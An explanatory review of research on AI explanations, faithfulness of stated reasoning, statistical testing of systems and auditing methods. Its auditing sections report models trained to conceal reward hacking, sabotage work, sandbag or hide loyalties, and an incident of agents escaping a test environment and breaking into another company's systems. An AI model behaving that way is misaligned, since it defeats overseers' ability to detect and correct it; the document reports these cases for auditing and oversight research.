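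People who think stated reasons are useful don't need them to be complete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model as long as it correlates with the behaviour they are watching for. Even at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, someone reading the reasoning would catch 25 percent of the answers that came from a hint, and most of those would look unremarkable without the reasoning.

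Others think that stated reasons are mainly persuasive text. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's made-up reasoning can be very convincing, and Lindsey and colleagues doubt that it would be acceptable for doctors to rely on a model's written reasoning. A fluent false explanation could discourage a doctor from checking an answer that they might have checked if it had come without reasons.

The hint tests support a compromise between these views. Reasoning that cites the manager's note as decisive is decent evidence that it was, though the imaginary calculator shows that a model's reasoning can also describe things that never happened. The note's absence from the reasoning is very weak evidence that it had no influence.

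A bank can do better by treating a stated reason as a prediction and testing it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically for odd behaviour in ordinary use. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked about a short function for generating random numbers, and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the function's range. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match what the code did with them. When they were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the cause. Some causes are hard to guess from the output. For example, one model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "hooked on being accepted" instead of "love being accepted".

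This kind of testing requires running the model again on altered input, which the bank can do but the refused applicant usually cannot.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, developers could instead train them on explanations known to be true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists several attempts, including training that makes the answer depend more on the written steps and training that rewards reasoning that lets others predict the model's behaviour. It cautions that researchers can establish the true explanations for only some tasks, so success on those may not carry over to others.

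*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an encouraging experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, such as how much each feature of a product should count. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how heavily they had weighted each feature. The reported and actual weights correlated at about 0.5, and further training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. Models without the first round of training gave answers unrelated to the weights, so guesswork doesn't explain the result. But the trained models may have memorised facts about their preferences and repeated them, without observing the decision process.

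Describing how a decision was made also seems to be a separate skill from making it. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models in training learn to make good decisions long before they can faithfully report how they make them, and the ability to report then appears quite suddenly. This fits the addition example, where Haiku could do the sum but couldn't describe how it did it.

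In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. They trained several models to describe what internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as the names of cities. An AI judge compared the descriptions with reference descriptions and gave Llama-3.1-8B 76 out of 100 on its own signals. Copying the description of the most similar signal in the training data scored 59, and Llama without this training scored 40. Qwen3-8B, from another family, scored 70 after the same training, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74 at best. Llama-3.1-8B's lead over both was much bigger on a kind of signal that none of the models had trained on.

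But a close relative, Llama-3-8B, described the signals about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from the models being built alike rather than from anything like self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also find that models explain similar models better.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when the task was to explain behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own response. The models improved substantially, even on hint tests they had not trained on, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the same conversation. When the researchers then trained pairs of models on data about each other, each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. If this holds more widely, a good explanation of a system's behaviour could come from an auditor with the same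 data instead of from the system itself.

Training models to write open-ended explanations, which is closer to what users want, had mixed results. The larger of two models improved from 59 to 68 percent accuracy at recognising when a hint had decided its answer, while the smaller one didn't improve. For other behaviour, the explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

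### When a true reason isn't enough

A stated reason can also be true and still mislead the person who acts on it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied models that explain refusals made by written rules, so the real reasons were known exactly. In one example, a family applying for US public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation gave the excess assets as the reason and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

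Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to documents or computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could get the request approved, without changing what the person had asked for. Arunkumar calls this property *recourse validity*. In symbols, an explanation has it when

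Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every R

where Δ is the set of cited facts that could change and each R is a set of facts sufficient for refusal. The explanation has to include at least one fact from every such set. In the housing example the sets are {assets} and {home}, so mentioning only the assets fails.

When a refusal could have several reasons, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave valid explanations 92 to 99 percent of the time. Mid-sized open models did so 44 to 97 percent of the time, and small ones 23 to 70 percent. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their rates from 40 to 77 percent without reasoning to 89 to 99 percent with it. But when four or more independent reasons applied, even the commercial models averaged only 84 percent at the low reasoning effort that most of them used.

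Checking whether the stated reasons are correct doesn't catch these failures. AI judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, but their scores barely distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. When Arunkumar asked the judges whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of them distinguished valid from invalid explanations almost perfectly.

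The measure is also lenient. It accepts an explanation if any change to the cited facts would reverse the decision, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar also had 13 models address the applicant directly and tested the exact changes they proposed, which worked 8 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the model. Real applicants may fare differently, since the cases were artificial and didn't reflect how common each situation is. Among benefit refusals with several reasons, 45 to 86 percent, depending on the programme, couldn't be reversed by changing anything within the applicant's control. The experiment didn't measure whether models tell applicants this.

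Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had the most room to improve. Giving three of the smaller models a complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, brought their average to 95 percent. Arunkumar recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions this way, from the rules that determined the decision. A model that isn't given the rules has no reliable basis for explaining a refusal. Gemma-4-31B gave valid explanations for every public housing refusal when it was given the rules, but for only 15 percent when it was not.

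## How outputs can be justified without looking inside

Faithful explanations are hard to get, so a bank or hospital may prefer to show that its system's outputs are right without explaining how the system produces them. People already accept this in medicine. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto points out that patients take prescription drugs without knowing how they work, because they trust the regulatory process.

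Some outputs are easy to justify one at a time. Anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95. Refusing a loan is harder to justify, because nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank has to rely on the system's record with other people, which justifies using the system in general rather than this particular refusal.

### Testing on held-out cases

The usual evidence for a system is a test on cases that the developers left out of its training data. According to Huang and Grote, the result is a reliable guide to future performance if the test set is large enough and future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Some philosophers go further and argue that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation.

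How many cases are enough depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose a system gets all *n* of its test cases right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

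p ≈ 3/n

3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below 0.1 percent, which still allows about 1,000 errors in a million decisions. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 percent. The developer would need three million clean tests to support a rate below one in a million.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases come from a minority, its bound is 3/60, or about 5 percent. A system that fails in one of every forty minority cases would still pass all 60 tests more than a fifth of the time. To lower the minority's bound to 0.1 percent, the developer would need 3,000 clean tests from that group alone. If the minority remains 2 percent of the sample, that requires 150,000 tests in total, unless the developer collects extra cases from the minority.

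Repeating a test adds no evidence if the result is always the same. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had a language model audit each of 24 flawed models three times. They calculated the effective number of tests as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model. The three runs always agreed, so ρ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as only 24. A developer who puts 1,000 questions to a chatbot in three nearly identical wordings may likewise have only 1,000 useful tests, with a bound of 0.3 percent.

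### Comparing error rates between groups

A good overall error rate can hide a bad one for some people. Suppose a model makes 147 errors on 2,940 majority applicants and 6 errors on 60 minority applicants. Its overall error rate is 5.1 percent, but its rate is 5 percent for the majority and 10 percent for the minority. The 95 percent interval for the minority's rate runs from about 5 to 20 percent, so the true rate could be about the same as the majority's or four times as high.

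*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models that predict asthma attacks, psychiatric readmissions and deaths in intensive care performed worse for poorer patients. It adds that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use for biased results.

The records may also omit the most important errors. A bank can count the borrowers it approved who then defaulted, but it has no record of which of the people it refused would have repaid. If a group suffers mainly from wrongful refusals, comparing default rates won't show it.

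### Trials and monitoring

Held-out tests measure how good a system's predictions are, not what happens when people act on them. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. A hospital can measure the system's effect by randomly choosing some wards to use it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those in the other wards. A good result shows that using the system helped on average, in that hospital, with those staff.

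Conditions can also change after testing. Huang and Grote note that many models do extremely well in training and then fail in the real world, sometimes because the population has changed and sometimes because the model relied on a misleading pattern in its data. For example, a lender's test records might all come from years of low interest rates and be of little use for predicting who will repay when rates are high.

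Developers can partly anticipate this by testing a system on cases more recent than those it was trained on. Liu and Yang trained their models on stroke patients who joined a trial up to March 1995 and tested them on patients who joined afterwards. But no test can include future patients, so organisations also need to monitor a system once it is in use.

Monitoring a system in use can catch failures that are too rare for a small test to find. A system that fails 0.1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 decisions. But someone has to recognise the failure, and by then it has happened to a real person. Recognising a bad loan decision may also take years, since borrowers don't default straight away. A bank can notice much sooner that its applicants have changed, but from this it learns only that the old test results may no longer apply.

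### When the target is wrong

Using health costs as a stand-in for health needs is a well-known case of a model accurately predicting the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm, affecting millions of people, that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. The programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

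An algorithm scored patients by their predicted health care costs. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

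A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have exposed this, because the costs in the test data reflected the same unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as an example of *label bias*, in which the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. The remedy is to choose a better outcome to predict. Healthcare Dive reported that predicting a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, reduced the bias by 84 percent in a simulation.

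Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem from outside the algorithm, by comparing its scores with separate evidence of illness. They didn't have to explain any individual score, but to find the cause they also had to know what the algorithm had learned to predict. A regulator with only scores and costs would have lacked both the evidence of illness and the knowledge of what the algorithm predicted.

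### When the test data share the mistake

Even when a model is tested on the right target, a dangerous error can improve its score. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

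Another model in the project was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than the others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that had learned this pattern might recommend sending asthmatics home without that care.

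Held-out records would not reveal the error, because the asthmatics in those records had received intensive care too. Rating them as low-risk would match their outcomes and improve the model's score. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the risk of death with intensive care, when the hospital needed to know the risk without it. A trial could measure that risk, but only by sending asthmatics home. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect unbiased data.

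The researchers were sure that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the network anyway because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might, for instance, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also received aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing the weight on asthma.

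Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which people can't read, so readability didn't reduce accuracy in this case. The model had learned the asthma pattern, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patterns have the same cause. The rule-based model had not learned a rule about chest pain, so nobody in the 1990s had known to worry about it.

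Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, observes that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the pattern, because asthmatics who get their usual treatment do die less often. An insurer could therefore be justified in using the same model that would be dangerous for a hospital to use, even though the test results are the same.

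This is a strong case for readable models, although reading the rule helped only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. Anyone who thought to check asthma could also have found the problem by entering the same patient into the neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two scores.

### Auditing by query

An outside auditor can run many such comparisons just by sending a system inputs and seeing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access. The developer doesn't have to reveal its code or data, and the same audit works on different systems and after a system changes. Auditors can also try cases that haven't come up yet. Cen and Alur acknowledge that such an audit can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

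They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a presumption in law. When there is little evidence, the choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose the rules allow a failure rate of at most 1 percent, and an auditor tests the system on 60 cases from a minority group and finds no failures. The system passes if the auditor has to prove a violation. But if the developer has to prove compliance, the system doesn't pass, because 60 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 5 percent.

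Liu and Yang measured how much an auditor can find by querying a model. They trained eight models on the stroke data, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 using only their predictions. Some flaws reversed the effect of an established risk factor, much like the asthma pattern. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest of the reversals, and a typical run took 16 minutes. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, so both had an advantage over a real auditor.

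GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of these were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs even on the models with no planted flaw. An auditor can check each report with further queries, and would have to before accusing anyone.

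The experiment also showed that a faithful description of a model can do little to justify its outputs. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that accounted, on average, for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs. Yet of 601 unexpected relationships it identified in the unflawed models, only 11 percent held up in the later patients, compared with 6 percent of relationships chosen at random. Liu and Yang conclude that, apart from the established risk factors, much of what such models learn is noise, which a faithful description reproduces.

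Summaries and averages can also hide evidence that a query audit has found. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor then generated about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test was fairly easy, since the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

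### What auditors gain from looking inside

Like every other test of behaviour, a query audit can mislead if the system recognises it as a test and behaves differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives several more reasons not to rely on query audits. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and they tend to miss the strange ones that get around a system's safeguards or trigger hidden behaviour. The 3/n bound doesn't help here, because it assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, while an attacker looks for the worst input possible. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

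With access to a model's parameters and internal signals, auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of searching blindly. They can also briefly retrain the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that the developer has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Querying the chatbot can only produce more conversations in which it doesn't seem to pander. Finding that nothing inside the model distinguished conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence, though Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for this are still imperfect.

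They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In the health-cost case, a line of documentation stating what the algorithm predicted would have been more useful than full access to its parameters.

Anthropic tested the value of access in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that a team with the model's parameters and training data uncovered the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the parameters from that of the training data. The teams may also have differed in skill, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*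 points out that people can't repeat the investigation once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters are public. After they trained the model to conceal its objective, the query methods they tried almost never revealed that objective. Inside the model, they found a signal that became active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws, for example by recommending films or adding pointless decimal places. They did not run a contest, so they don't know whether an auditor would have understood what the signal meant.

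*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found that query methods worked best. Researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37 percent of the time. The best query tools, which used a second model to generate a wide variety of prompts, raised this to more than 50 percent. Tools for looking inside helped mainly with the easier models. One exception was a group of models that opposed AI regulation, where a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words raised the success rate from 0 to 88 percent.

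These rates are inflated because the agent could submit up to ten guesses. But it often failed to use accurate evidence from its tools, so a more skilled investigator might gain more from looking inside.

Querying the models worked poorly in the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, where one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Detectors that read the models' internal activity did better, until the first team gave the models unusual behaviors that set off false alarms. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But the same training also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so it could remove the underperformance without showing which models had been.

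These results are easier to reconcile if the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. On three tasks, Goyal and colleagues varied how much simulated auditors could see of a model, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had.

| The auditor's task | Using outputs alone | What seeing inside added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Accurate with enough queries and computing power | Very little |
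| Tell whether the developer swapped the model's answer for its answer to another input | No better than guessing, however many queries | AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 replies | AUC of 0.98 with 3,000 replies |

An auditor who sees enough outputs can measure the gap between two groups, because the gap is a property of the outputs. A swapped answer looks normal from outside, and more queries don't help the auditor detect it. The first two tasks used small artificial models with only five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to real systems, but the reason for the difference should.

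Access to a model can also give an auditor false confidence. The lie detectors with the most data and full access had an average AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. More access made the detectors worse at detecting some kinds of lie.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI systems decide how much access outside auditors get, and often limit them to sending queries. To make queries more informative, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators query versions of a model that don't refuse requests, since refusals can hide what the model is able to do.

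Companies resist wider access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. Confidential inspection could reduce the risk of exposing them, and some laws now require audits. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

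## Whether reliable results make explanation unnecessary

A hospital can have thorough evidence that an AI system is reliable without being able to explain any of its recommendations. Some philosophers think the hospital should use the system anyway. They argue that a good way of making decisions is one that usually gets them right, and that tests can measure how often a system is right without anyone knowing how it works. If these philosophers are right, explanations may be welcome, but nobody should require them. Requiring them would even do harm where the systems people can understand make more mistakes.

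In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) compares this reasoning to an idea in John Rawls's political philosophy. Criminal trials sometimes convict innocent people, but the procedure is still just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and each verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently. On this view, a good enough record would also justify each of a system's outputs, including the wrong ones.

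### Medicines that nobody could explain

In a 2019 defence of the argument, which Buijsman discusses, London points out that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

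London concludes that where nobody understands the underlying causes well, hospitals shouldn't give up accuracy for explainability. A less accurate system leaves more diseases undiagnosed and sends more people for tests they don't need.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) develop Babic's earlier point about trust in prescription drugs. They argue that this trust depends on the regulator's values as well as its trials, because people would stop trusting an approved drug if they thought the regulator didn't care about patients' safety.

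A drug trial, however, measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while the usual test of a model measures only its predictions. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, and a model needs a similar limit. The pneumonia model was suitable for pricing insurance but would have been dangerous for deciding which patients to send home. The history of medicine therefore supports using an opaque system for the purpose tested in a successful trial, but gives much weaker support for using one that has only a good test score.

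### Trusting an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a given dose is right if the system is reliable, because a reliable system is more likely to be right next time than one that has merely been lucky. Besides test scores, their evidence of reliability includes checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results are a by-product of the model's simplifications, the history of successful and unsuccessful systems, and expert judgement. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on its test data but would fail this broader standard, because experts know that faces are no guide to criminality.

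Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation methods can create trust. A second program may produce a heatmap or decision tree that is supposed to show how the first works, but a doctor then has to trust the second program, which is just as hard to understand. This objection is fair for heatmaps but less convincing for counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check them.

People can trust an AI system's output and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a system detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing an output but not acting on it, which requires further discussion between doctors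 and, usually, with the patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that some of these arguments are compelling but that there are still reasons for fear. They first discuss the gap between believing an output and acting on it.

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that people who want interpretable models usually want them as a means to something else, such as justification or protection from discrimination, and overlook other ways to get it. According to Buijsman, Krishnan thinks a reliable track record can provide the justification, and comparing outcomes between groups can reveal discrimination. But such comparisons can miss bias, as a comparison of costs alone would have done with the health-costs algorithm.

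Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without asking what actually led the judge to the decision. They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough for trust. Their example is a method of allocating donated organs that is simple and fair, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who read that rule would trust the method less. The example also shows how explanations can be useful, though Babic and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. So few patients drive red sports cars that comparing outcomes might never expose the rule, but anyone who read it would see the problem immediately.

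### Which decisions need an explanation

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that whether an explanation is necessary depends on the decision, not on what made it. A parent reasonably demands an explanation from a child who hits her brother, but not from one who suddenly starts dancing. Robbins would not ask for explanations from a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program was about 30 seconds faster than human operators and was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the operators. Robbins says that if the program misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it.

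A footnote in the same paper raises the problem that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one, and so miss cases they would have caught on their own. The program could then cause deaths even though it is more accurate than the operators.

Robbins thinks good results are not always enough. Nobody would accept the record of even the world's best heart surgeon as a reason for leaving a sponge inside a patient. Robbins would not let an opaque system refuse loans, because a refusal needs reasons that someone can assess.

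Robbins also thinks that a system that could explain itself wouldn't solve the problem. An explanation is only useful to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that person could write the rules directly instead of training a model. Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and still need data to find the best way to combine them. This seems right, since a bank may know that missed payments matter but still need a model to work out whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 12 points or 3.

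Bryson relies on liability instead, and trusts vendors who must answer for their systems to balance transparency against performance, though Bryson doubts that the two conflict. Some vendors would choose a readable system anyway, because developers who understand its parts find faults more easily. But liability works only when somebody notices the harm and can trace it to the vendor. The compulsory development records Bryson proposes would help trace the harm, but they would not help a refused loan applicant who would have repaid, because nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

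### How accurate advice can lead to worse decisions

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter, but disputes the assumption that a more accurate system must improve them. In high-stakes work, a system usually advises a person who makes the final decision. Its accuracy then matters only to the extent that the person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

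A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a doctor working alone is right with probability *h* and the system is right with probability *a*. When they disagree, the doctor switches to the system's answer in a share *s* of cases, with no ability to tell which of them is right. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

h + s × (a − h)

If the doctor is right 80 percent of the time, the system is right 90 percent of the time, and the doctor defers to the system in a random half of their disagreements, the final decisions are right 85 percent of the time. Always deferring raises this to 90 percent, but then the doctor's opinion has no effect on the decision. To do better than 90 percent, the doctor has to recognise the system's mistakes. If only the doctor is right in 6 cases out of 100 and only the system is right in 16, a doctor who always sided with the correct answer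 would be right 96 percent of the time.

People are often bad at judging when to rely on an AI system's answer, according to the experiments Buijsman reviews. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then let them reconsider after seeing the answers of a system with 86 percent accuracy. Participants were right 55.5 percent of the time without the advice and 53.9 percent with it. Buijsman attributes this to participants keeping their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. That can't be the whole reason, because switching at random in the other 28 percent should have raised their accuracy to about 64 percent. Either they tended to switch when the system was wrong, or the system did worse on the reviews they saw than its overall accuracy suggests.

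Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't help them much in deciding how much to rely on it. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

Good systems can also make people careless. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. Something similar may have happened in a study of GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. GPT-4 improved their performance by 40 percent on a creative product task, but on a business problem that it handled badly, those who used it did 23 percent worse than those who didn't. A short training session on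 using GPT-4 made the drop larger, 29 percent compared with 16 percent for users without training. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of the drop is out of date, but people are still tempted to copy an answer that looks good.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise thinks opacity matters in medicine when it stops clinicians and machines from making good decisions together, or when it hides whether a model will work on new patients. Doctors may also refuse to use systems they can't understand, and a system's accuracy doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. Some supporters of accuracy call a preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable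 ones.

This evidence could instead be a reason to remove the person from the decision. If the system is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor can't tell when it is wrong, then under the formula it is better to follow the system every time. Overruling it does more harm as the gap in accuracy grows. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

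Buijsman's other argument from outcomes is that an explanation might show developers what to fix after a system makes a mistake. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. That mistake was easy to diagnose without looking inside the software, but subtler ones are not. Buijsman admits that the argument may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to correct a neural network other than retraining it on different data.

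### When explanations help people catch errors

If the problem is that people can't tell good advice from bad, explanations might solve it. Krishnan suggests that to combine their own judgement with a system's output, people only need to know which features the system used. However, Buijsman cites four studies in which showing people the importance of each feature, or a counterfactual, improved their decisions little or not at all.

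Buijsman doesn't take this as evidence against explanation. People in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so perhaps they never understood it, and the experiments show little about what real understanding would achieve.

An earlier set of experiments makes that defence harder to accept. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether participants could see how they calculated a price. People who saw the workings of a model with few features understood it well enough to predict its outputs better, but they followed its advice no more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently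 because they had too much information to deal with.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose systems about as accurate as the participants, which made the test fairer. When a system is more accurate than its users, an explanation that only makes them agree more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them catch any errors. When the system and its users are equally accurate, agreeing more often doesn't improve results. The AI's advice did improve accuracy, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

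Explanations have worked better when they made the answer easier to check. Buijsman cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025) in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance and improved performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where checking a marked route is far quicker than finding one. De Jong and colleagues gave people only partial explanations, to make them think for themselves.

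In Spatola's 2024 experiment, people worked on reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more. When its accuracy later fell, they relied on it just as much as before, and the people who had relied on it most did worst. The explanations seem to have kept people more alert, although relying less on a chatbot helps only when it is wrong.

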